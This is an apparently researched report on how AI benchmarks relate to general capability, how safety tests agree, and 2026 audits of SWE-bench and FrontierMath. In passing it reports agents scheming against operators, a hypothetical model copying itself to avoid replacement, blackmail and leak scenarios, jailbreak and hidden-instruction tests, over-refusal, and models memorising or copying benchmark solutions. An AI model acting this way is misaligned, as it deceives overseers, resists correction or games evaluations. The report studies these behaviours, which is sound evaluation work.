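A single scale works less well when it includes humans as well as AI models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for models. Such a benchmark would need a separate difficulty rating for each group, so the project tries four skill dimensions instead of one.

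### "Claudiness" and other small dimensions

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that remains after accounting for the main dimension. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and fills in missing scores from those of similar models. The first component explained about half of the variation and gave every benchmark listed a positive weight of similar size. The second was only borderline statistically significant.

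The second component gave high positive weights to tests of agents, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld. It gave negative weights to VideoMME and VPCT, which test vision, and to FrontierMath Tier 4. The author first interpreted it as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics, and a colleague recognised this as the profile of Claude models. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

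Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores correlate. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Scores would rise together in either world, but the contingent world leaves more room for a model that is excellent at one thing and mediocre at others. In that world, a benchmark that looks redundant today could become informative if developers' priorities diverged.

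The Claude pattern slightly favours the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't make its models equally strong at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence. The component was barely significant, and filling in missing scores may have affected it. The models are also old now, and Anthropic's priorities may have changed since.

Zhu provides better evidence that a second dimension can be useful even when it is too small to pass the usual tests. Parallel analysis kept only one factor for the 12 benchmarks. But Zhu also predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, each from the other 11, using either one factor or three. With the methods that predicted best, using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The scores had a variance of about 1, so the reduction is roughly 4% of the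 total variance.

The advantage wasn't confined to those four benchmarks, so they don't appear to form a separate professional-work dimension. The advantage also disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. The 96 configurations include some models at several reasoning settings, so a method may have learned from near copies of the results it was predicting. The result suggests that one number leaves out some real differences, but it doesn't show what they are.

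Studies that count the abilities get very different answers. According to Zhu's review, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks, while Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight from 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule and a target for the total variation explained, which tend to keep more factors than parallel analysis does. Both studies had too few models relative to the number of tasks or benchmarks to give a dependable count of AI models' abilities.

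### Predicting a ranking and covering a subject

Very few questions are often enough to predict how models will rank. In *metabench* (2024), Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues applied item response theory to 28,632 questions from six benchmarks, using results from more than 5,000 models. According to Navasardyan and Davtyan's summary, less than 3% of the questions (fewer than 860) were enough to reconstruct the full scores.

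Shi and colleagues report an even larger reduction. On 52 of Harbor's benchmarks, three well-chosen tasks from each benchmark reproduced the ranking of the 16 configurations with an average correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.99 for WideSearch, where agents gather information from the web, and 0.75 for CyberGym. Like Ramprasath's MMLU result, these figures are probably too optimistic, because the team chose the tasks using the same configurations it then ranked.

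A short test can predict how a long test ranks models without covering everything the long test does. In Harbor's experiment, all configurations got the same score on 731 of the 6,627 tasks. These tasks don't affect the ranking, so the analysis of individual tasks left them out. But developers can still use tasks that every model fails to decide what to work on, and users can use tasks that every model passes to judge what is probably safe to delegate.

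The best short suite also depends on its purpose. Sha and Zhao found that the set of four Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks that best reproduced the full ranking was IFEval, MATH, BBH and MMLU-Pro, which kept about 97% of model pairs in the same order. This set includes both near-duplicates, presumably because the full average counts them both. Three benchmarks chosen for being dissimilar (IFEval, MATH and MuSR) kept about 92% of pairs in order, and only five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten. The first set is better for reproducing the leaderboard with fewer benchmarks, but the second might be better for learning different things about a model.

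Predictions based on past models can also fail for new ones. Mathematics and physics scores on MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.99 among the models that Sha and Zhao studied, so either score closely predicted the other. If a developer trained a model heavily on physics alone, its mathematics score might no longer predict its physics score. An evaluator who had dropped the physics questions as redundant would miss the improvement.

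## Do safety evaluations measure more than general capability?

Some safety evaluations mostly repeat the results of capability benchmarks, while others measure something different. Tests of moral knowledge and factual accuracy tend to rank models by general capability, but tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests mostly don't. The safety tests that don't track capability often rank models differently from one another, so there is little evidence of a single "safety" dimension alongside general capability.

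### The "Safetywashing" test

The standard way to check a safety benchmark against capability comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, and standardised each benchmark's scores.
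2. They gave each model a capability score, which was its position on the largest principal component of those scores. This component explained 70.8% of the variation. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.
3. They reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer, then calculated the rank correlation between each safety benchmark and the capability score.

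The table shows some of the results. A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Hard science questions | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Coping with typos and altered wording | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
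| Equal treatment in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding harmful choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with models' general capability.

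That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA is on the list because its hard questions were meant to help researchers learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers report it as a capability benchmark, so its high correlation with general capability is expected.

Ren and colleagues judged each safety benchmark's correlation with the combined capability score against 0.675, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks. That standard is somewhat too low, because the 12 capability benchmarks typically correlated with the combined score at about √0.708, or 0.84. By the higher standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like ordinary capability benchmarks, but AdvGLUE looks less like one.

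The low correlations are also uncertain. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval around Discrim-Eval's 0.33 runs from about −0.06 to 0.64. The models were from the Llama 3 and Mixtral generation, so these figures are now mostly of historical interest.

### What a correlation with capability can show

If scores on a safety benchmark closely track general capability, a higher score is poor evidence of separate progress on safety, because a larger model would probably score higher without any extra safety work.

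A safety property still matters if it improves with general capability. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer to consult, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that more capable models will still have. This is reasonable if safety keeps improving with capability, but the correlation doesn't guarantee that it will. Companies that build more capable models may also do more safety training, so the correlation may partly reflect training that they could stop doing.

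A benchmark can also track capability across many models and still be useful for studying one. The Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, shows why. In its simplest form, it is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score splits into two parts:

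Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and its stated confidence is always 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time and its stated confidence is always 100%. Its overconfidence adds 0.01 to its Brier score, but the total is 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better.

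Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure of calibration alone correlated at 0.20. The Brier score is therefore misleading for comparing calibration between models. It can still show whether a new technique has improved a single model's calibration, because that model's accuracy stays roughly the same.

Tests of dangerous capability can be expected to correlate strongly with general capability, because a model that knows more biology will usually know more about dangerous biology. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from safetywashing because a developer can't improve a model's score by making it more capable. But a strong negative correlation makes a ranking just as predictable as a strong positive one. Capability accounts for about 77% of the variation in the models' ranks on WMDP's biology questions (the square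 of a rank correlation of magnitude 0.875).

The test is more informative when a developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, because general capability would then be a poor guide to the result. Developers also need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, which they can't infer from its rank among other models.

### Results from newer models

The broadest later check largely supports the 2024 findings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, leaving 48 for analysis. About half the models came out after October 2024, and the main patterns held among both older and newer models.

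Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and "unsafe behaviour" correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks in their own group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The unsafe-behaviour group includes WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge, so part of this result reflects the tendency of models with more general knowledge to have more dangerous knowledge too.

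Results from studies of agents are less consistent. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used MMLU and GPQA to measure the capability of models released in 2024 and 2025. They compared capability with success on retail tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks. They later added more models to the two safety comparisons.

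| Outcome | Correlation with capability, first group | Correlation with capability, expanded group |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeding at retail tasks | 0.60 (20) | – |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21) | 0.34 (41) |

More capable models did better at the retail tasks, but there was no similarly clear pattern for safety. Both changes between the first and expanded groups were within the margin of error. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety across developers, which would be hard to explain if capability alone determined safety.

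In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools, safety correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with capability, as measured by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. By contrast, more capable agents misbehaved more on average in the AgentMisalignment benchmark, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026). These results come from different models and different measures of capability, so they can't show which pattern is typical.

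The scoring rule can also determine whether a test tracks capability. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what an agent did and decide whether each is safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right (precision) with the share of unsafe records the model catches (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Wang and colleagues found that F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76. For the same answers, the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless correlated with MMLU at only 0.16.

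A model can also score well on F1 without distinguishing safe records from unsafe ones. About 52.7% of R-Judge's records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 0.69, which is higher than that of five of the 21 models tested. A developer could therefore raise a model's R-Judge score by making it more likely to answer "unsafe" on every record, even if it became no better at telling the two kinds apart.

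### Do safety tests with the same label agree?

Safety benchmarks that share a label often rank models differently. Desai and colleagues labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or refusal. Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked models similarly. But correlations between benchmarks with the same safety label (refusal, bias or detection of unsafe content) varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative.

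In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues predicted models' answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they first gave each model one ability score, then a separate score for each benchmark. They measured how often the predictions gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one. Using separate scores increased this by about 1.2 percentage points for capability benchmarks with the same label and 3.2 points for safety benchmarks with the same label. The safety benchmarks therefore had less in common with each other than the capability benchmarks did, though the difference is modest.

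Weak agreement between the benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is bad, because they could be measuring separate problems, such as bias against women in hiring decisions and bias in answers about religion. But an evaluator who calls both "bias" and reports only one will give readers the wrong impression.

#### Bias and refusal

BBQ tests for social bias with questions that mention people from different social groups. One describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

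Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Ren and colleagues had found that the correlation was 0.77 for BBQ questions where the text gives the answer and −0.37 for ambiguous ones. Commercial model releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so readers may be looking at another reasoning score.

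Refusal tests have the opposite problem, because a faulty model can score well. A model that refuses everything will get a perfect score on a list of harmful requests. Over-refusal tests therefore use harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Desai and colleagues found that models that did better on one kind of test tended to do worse on the other. A refusal score is much easier to interpret alongside an over-refusal score.

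#### Harmful compliance

The evidence of agreement is better for tests of harmful compliance, which measure whether a model helps with a request it should refuse. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks that take several steps. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks. When they allowed for similarities between models from the same developer, the 95% interval was 0.17 to 0.97. The two tests probably measure something in common, but it isn't clear how much.

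Benchmarks can also agree because they share questions. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed the data from *Safetywashing* and compared the benchmarks that hadn't tracked capability. Most correlated very weakly, but the three jailbreak tests agreed closely. All three apply their attacks to harmful requests from the same benchmark, HarmBench. This suggests that a model that resists one method of attack tends to resist the others, but it doesn't show that the result would hold for different requests.

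Agent-safety tests that measure different things rank models very differently. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. Wang and colleagues had results for 18 models on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and four of those models show the disagreement. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Recognising harmless records (R-Judge) | Resisting hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Not completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
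|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Each of the first three models ranks first among all 18 on one of the tests. Llama-3.1-8B's high AgentHarm score may partly reflect limited capability, because the test counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A developer who chose an agent on that score alone could pick one that attackers can easily hijack.

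Li and colleagues found no agreement either when they ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages about 0.25 for four unrelated rankings, and got 0.10. The four benchmarks covered three different risks, so this is evidence against a general safety ranking, but not against agreement among tests of the same risk.

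#### Deception and sycophancy

These comparisons provide almost no evidence of whether different tests of deception agree, or whether different tests of sycophancy do. Researchers often use TruthfulQA in experiments on deception, but it tests whether a model's answers are true. A model that repeats a myth it has learned is wrong without being deceptive. A test of deception has to show whether the model contradicts its own beliefs or conceals what it is doing.

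Small changes in the design of tests for concealed misbehaviour can have a large effect on the results. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark for scheming, in which agents pursue their own goals against their operators' interests. Removing one tool from one scenario reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. Two teams could therefore test the same model for scheming and reach opposite conclusions because one gave it an extra tool.

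Both Ren and colleagues and Desai and colleagues used the same sycophancy questions, written by a language model. Neither group compared them with an independently designed test, so their results can't show whether different sycophancy tests agree.

### Do answers to questions predict what agents do?

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to show how an agent built on the same model would behave. They point to four differences between answering a questionnaire and working as an agent:

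- **Inputs:** A questionnaire gives a short description with the relevant facts picked out, while an agent may have to find them among emails, files and chat messages.
- **Outputs:** A questionnaire usually offers a few choices, while an agent can use tools in many ways, including ones the test's designers never considered.
- **Interaction:** An agent's actions change its surroundings, and it then has to respond to the changes.
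- **Internal processing:** The software around an agent helps to structure its planning and reasoning.

In one example, a model answers a questionnaire about whether it would secretly copy itself if its company were going to replace it tomorrow. A real agent might learn of the replacement from one email among messages about lunch and fire safety. Nobody would ask it about copying itself, so it would have to notice the opportunity and think of the idea.

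This is a good reason not to assume that the answers carry over, but it doesn't show how often they fail to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question empirical. Their criticism also applies to some of the tests that looked most distinct from capability in 2024, including MACHIAVELLI, which they count as a questionnaire because the model chooses from a list of actions in a story.

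Wang and colleagues' comparison of R-Judge with AgentHarm offers some indirect evidence, since R-Judge tests whether models recognise danger and AgentHarm tests whether they cause harm. The two appeared to conflict among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. A model's ability to recognise harmless behaviour was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would carry out harmful tasks. But R-Judge doesn't ask models about their own conduct, so a well-designed questionnaire that does might predict better.

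SG-Bench tests safety in several formats, which allows a closer comparison. In the study by Desai and colleagues, model rankings on its multiple-choice version were closer to those on other multiple-choice tests than to those on tests in which models wrote their own answers to harmful requests. SG-Bench's multiple-choice rankings correlated at about 0.5 with those from a law-school admission test. Choosing the safe answer may therefore depend partly on skills that have little to do with refusing harmful requests.

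Desai and colleagues found that a shared format predicted agreement across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label. Format and label are hard to separate, because most of the refusal tests used a language model to grade free-text answers while the reasoning tests didn't.

Even when a model isn't acting as an agent, its answers can change with the setting. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant through both ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, asking 401 questions from BBQ and another safety benchmark three times in each setting. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to eight points, and the model gave inconsistent answers to as many as 21% of the questions. A questionnaire score from the API might therefore not describe the chatbot that most people use.

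### Crowded and neglected risks

Even a large number of safety tests can leave important risks untested. Li and colleagues classified 40 agent safety benchmarks by the main risk or risks each one addresses.

| Risk | Benchmarks mainly about it |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 |
| Corrupted memory or stored information | 7 |
| Loss of human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Hidden instructions | 5 |
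| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Pursuing goals in unacceptable ways | 4 |
| Physical and other real-world effects | 3 |
| Unreliable behaviour | 0 |

Seven of the 40 benchmarks touch on unreliable behaviour, but none is mainly about it. An evaluator could run all 40 and still learn little about whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rephrases a task, or whether one mistake leads to others.

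The crowded categories also have gaps. Six of the seven memory benchmarks are devoted to memory, and all six study what happens when someone tampers with an agent's memory or the information it retrieves. None tests what happens when an agent summarises a long conversation to save space and drops an instruction such as "confirm before acting". This can happen without an attacker, and Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which it led to destructive actions.

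*Bench-2-CoP*, a 2025 paper by Prandi and colleagues, matched existing benchmark questions to the list of risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It also found substantial gaps in coverage, according to *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026).

Emmerson and colleagues built on that work with a public dashboard, released in September 2026. It groups 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks under the Code's four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The team tested 18 models on reworded versions of the questions and placed the same requests in simulated work settings, with documents and earlier messages. Users can see which benchmarks contribute to each rating.

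The dashboard treats capability differently from the *Safetywashing* method. Instead of checking whether safety scores merely reflect capability, it lets users count capability as a source of risk:

rating = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a capability score and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets a rating of 80 if w is 0, about 57 if w is 0.5 and 40 if w is 1, when the safety tests have no effect. A rating that combines the two scores can't show whether a developer has improved its safeguards, though it may be sensible to worry more about a capable model.

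The four ratings may also overlap more than they appear to. The dashboard's published ratings rank nine developers in nearly the same order for every risk, with rank correlations above 0.9 between all six pairs of risks. This may be because developers that work hard on one risk also work hard on the others, but all four ratings also use the same rewording methods, simulated settings and graders, which could make them more alike. The graders for free-text answers were models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with the highest ratings, though these models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

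Scores fall by 14 to 37 points when the dashboard counts only a model's worst response to each question instead of averaging its responses. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of reworded questions still tested the original harm, and the share was lowest for manipulation.

Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven and that some harms may be missing. Users may not notice these gaps. In a survey of 21 people who had tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores didn't represent.

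## When is it worth running overlapping evaluations?

A second evaluation of the same ability is worth running if it is likely to go wrong for different reasons than the first. Asking a model the same questions again and marking the answers with the same key mostly duplicates effort, because any mistake in the key affects both scores. Agreement between the two scores is better evidence when another team wrote the questions or marked the answers differently.

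### How much a second measurement helps

Suppose evaluators average the scores from k evaluations of the same ability. Each score misses the true value by some error, which includes chance as well as lasting faults such as wrong answer keys. Every error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains σ² once for each evaluation and rσ² once for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Averaging divides the sum by k, which divides the variance by k²:

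error variance = (kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²)/k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

If two evaluations each have error variance σ² and their errors have correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + r)/2. Adding the second evaluation halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but cuts it by only 5% when r = 0.9. The table shows the remaining variance as a percentage of a single evaluation's variance.

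| Evaluations | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 | 95 |
| 3 | 33 | 67 | 93 |
| 5 | 20 | 60 | 92 |
| 25 | 4 | 52 | 90 |

The variance never falls below rσ², however many evaluations there are. When r is 0.5, even 25 evaluations give a slightly higher variance than two with unrelated errors.

Two evaluations can have highly correlated scores even if their errors are unrelated. Two excellent mathematics tests, for example, will rank models alike because both measure ability accurately. Evaluators can calculate score correlations from a leaderboard, but they can't calculate error correlations without knowing the true values. In practice, they have to estimate error correlations from what the evaluations share, such as questions, answer keys, software or staff.

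Reruns of one benchmark share much of their error. Suppose a score's error variance is 25, of which 16 comes from the choice of questions and faults in them, and 9 from random variation between runs. Two runs share the question error, so the correlation between their errors, r, is 16/25, or 0.64. Averaging 25 runs reduces the variance to 16 + 9/25, or about 16.4, and more runs can't reduce it below 16.

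Epoch AI met this limit with FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the benchmark's base set of problems (Tiers 1–3). One run solved 29% of the problems, and all 32 together solved 46%. Doubling the number of runs from 16 to 32 added only 1.5 points. The model then had 100 more tries at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it failed every time.

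Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of the problems when it estimated how many AI models could solve. It later found errors in about 43% of the base set. If the ten unsolved problems were typical, about four of them had errors, and one couldn't tell from 132 attempts at each whether a problem was hard or its answer key was wrong.

### What the 2026 audits found

Audits in 2026 found serious faults in three benchmarks that developers had relied on heavily. Their percentages are easy to misread because the auditors sometimes examined only part of a benchmark.

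| Benchmark | What reviewers examined | Faulty | Share of those examined | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 often failed | 82 | 59.4% | At least 16.4% of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro (AI agents' review) | 286 tasks flagged by a filter | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% of 731 public tasks |
| SWE-bench Pro (engineers' review) | The same 286 tasks | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% of 731 public tasks |
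| FrontierMath | 350 problems | 147 | 42% | 42% of 350 |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the first audit, in which at least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests rejected working code over details that weren't in the instructions. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't part of the instructions.

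In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review every task to prevent such faults, but the faults in these 82 tasks still got through. Reviewers who follow the same instructions can easily miss the same things, so three approvals may be worth much less than three unrelated checks.

The faults also make very high scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5's 97.0% on the Vals AI leaderboard means it failed about 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. The model may have memorised solutions or become better at guessing what the tests wanted, or the audit may have been too harsh.

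When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it later audited that benchmark and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken. Leading models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

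Both benchmarks take their tasks and tests from past changes to software projects. Programmers wrote each test to check one particular change, and OpenAI thinks this is why many of the tests reject other valid solutions. A developer who ran both benchmarks would therefore have had less protection against error than they might have expected from two separate benchmarks.

Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems had errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). These changes covered 42% of the problems.

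Scores rose across the board after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This can happen because an error that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the models' order. Relying on one benchmark is therefore riskier for someone who needs the score itself, for example to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, than for someone who needs only the ranking. Rankings can change too, as they did on SWE-bench Verified when Wang and colleagues removed the tasks they had flagged.

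The change in scores could be large. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4 before the correction and 72.5% after it. The first score is 17 of 48 private problems. If the model still solved those 17 and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. The corrections could explain nearly all of the increase only if the model solved every corrected problem, so chance or different settings probably contributed too.

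### Checks by another team

An audit is a measurement that another team can repeat. For example, OpenAI had used two SWE-bench Verified tasks to illustrate unreliable grading, and Wang and colleagues' AI auditor flagged both without access to OpenAI's article. This example covers only two tasks, and OpenAI presumably chose particularly clear cases.

The comparison with the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 is more informative. The maintainers found 21 faults on their own, and the AI auditor found 14 of those. It also reported 11 faults in seven tasks that the maintainers hadn't included, and a manual review fully confirmed eight. Each side found real faults that the other had missed, as one would expect if their errors were at least partly unrelated.

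OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro were less independent. The engineers formed their own judgement before looking at the AI analysis, which helped. But both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so neither could find faults in the other 445.

In a comment on *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an outsider reported checking the whole set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figures look higher partly because they also count tasks whose tests are too lenient. Engineers gave leniency as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents for 4.1%. Without those tasks, OpenAI's estimates fall to about 25% and 23%, respectively, close to the top of the commenter's range. A forum comment is weak evidence by itself, but this one makes it less likely that OpenAI's filter produced the high rate.

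A similar-looking number from Datacurve is harder to use as confirmation. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that SWE-bench Pro's tests gave the wrong verdict in roughly one-third of the trials it reviewed. A trial is one attempt at a task, so this isn't the share of faulty tasks. Datacurve was also presenting a competing benchmark, which gave it a reason to emphasise SWE-bench Pro's faults.

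### A different method for the same ability

Another team that reruns the same automatic tests will usually repeat the tests' mistakes. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects instead reviewed 296 AI-written contributions themselves, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

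OpenAI's audit found that strict tests reject good code and make scores too low. METR's study found that tests can also make scores too high, because they ignore other requirements of a project and accept code its maintainers wouldn't use. If half of a model's passing solutions were unusable, a model that scored 60% would have usable solutions for only about 30% of the tasks, plus any good ones that the tests wrongly rejected. Rerunning the automatic tests wouldn't reveal either error.

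METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after comments from maintainers, as human programmers usually do. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the three projects studied may not represent all twelve in the benchmark. The study is therefore better evidence that code can pass tests without being usable than it is of how often this happens with current models.

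### Private questions as a check on public ones

A private counterpart to a public evaluation contains similar questions that the developer hasn't seen. If a model has memorised the public answers, it should do worse on the private questions. But the private questions may also be harder, so evaluators need scores from other models for comparison. If one model scores 80% on the public questions and 65% on the private ones, while comparable models drop by only 5 points, the extra 10-point drop suggests that the first model had an advantage on the public set.

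OpenAI demonstrated the need for such checks on SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about what they had memorized of each task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact code change for one task when given only the task's identifier. This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how much contamination raised the models' scores.

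FrontierMath allows a direct comparison of a model's scores on problems its developer could and couldn't see. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-back problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see (11%).

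If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, one would expect the opposite pattern. The result is therefore reassuring, but eight problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage, and the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

A private set is less useful as a check if readers don't know who has seen it. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledges that many contributors didn't know the details of OpenAI's sponsorship. It also announced the partnership without initially explaining what data OpenAI owned or could see.

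### Easier and harder versions

Two tests of different difficulty cover a wider range of models than a single test, and the pair stays useful after models saturate the easier test. In October 2025, the best score on a single run of FrontierMath's base set was 29%, while models had solved only nine problems in total from the harder Tier 4 set. At that time, the base set was better for measuring differences between most models.

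By June 2026, the base set could hardly separate the leaders. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.0% and GPT-5.5 Pro 87.7% on a leaderboard quoted by Digital Applied. On Tier 4, Fable 5 led 87.8% to 78.0%. That gap is four of 41 private problems and could easily be due to chance, though Digital Applied calls it a clear lead. Tier 4 separated Fable 5 more clearly from Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56.1%.

Tests at different difficulty levels can still have related errors. The 2026 correction affected about 43% of the base set and 38% of the harder Tier 4. Anyone who treated the two scores as independent confirmation of a model's mathematical ability would have been too confident.

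Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces a newer set of 68 problems without a conventional answer key. Models must write their solutions in Lean, a programming language that allows a computer to check a proof. This avoids errors in the answer key, but someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50, and Epoch AI used AI for the other 18. Epoch AI warns that some of the translations may contain errors.

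### Costs and double weighting

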